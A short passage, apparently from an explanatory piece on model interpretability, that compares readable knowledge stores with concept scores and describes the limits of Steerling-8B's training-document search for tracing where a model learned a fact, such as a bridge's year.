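A readable store suits questions about a particular date or name, while concept scores may reveal that a model's general treatment of a subject depends on something it shouldn't. The two approaches could also be used together. Steerling-8B's search for similar training documents doesn't show which document the model learned a fact from, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it does. But if the search found an old article about the bridge, an investigator would have good reason to suspect that the weights already contained the year.
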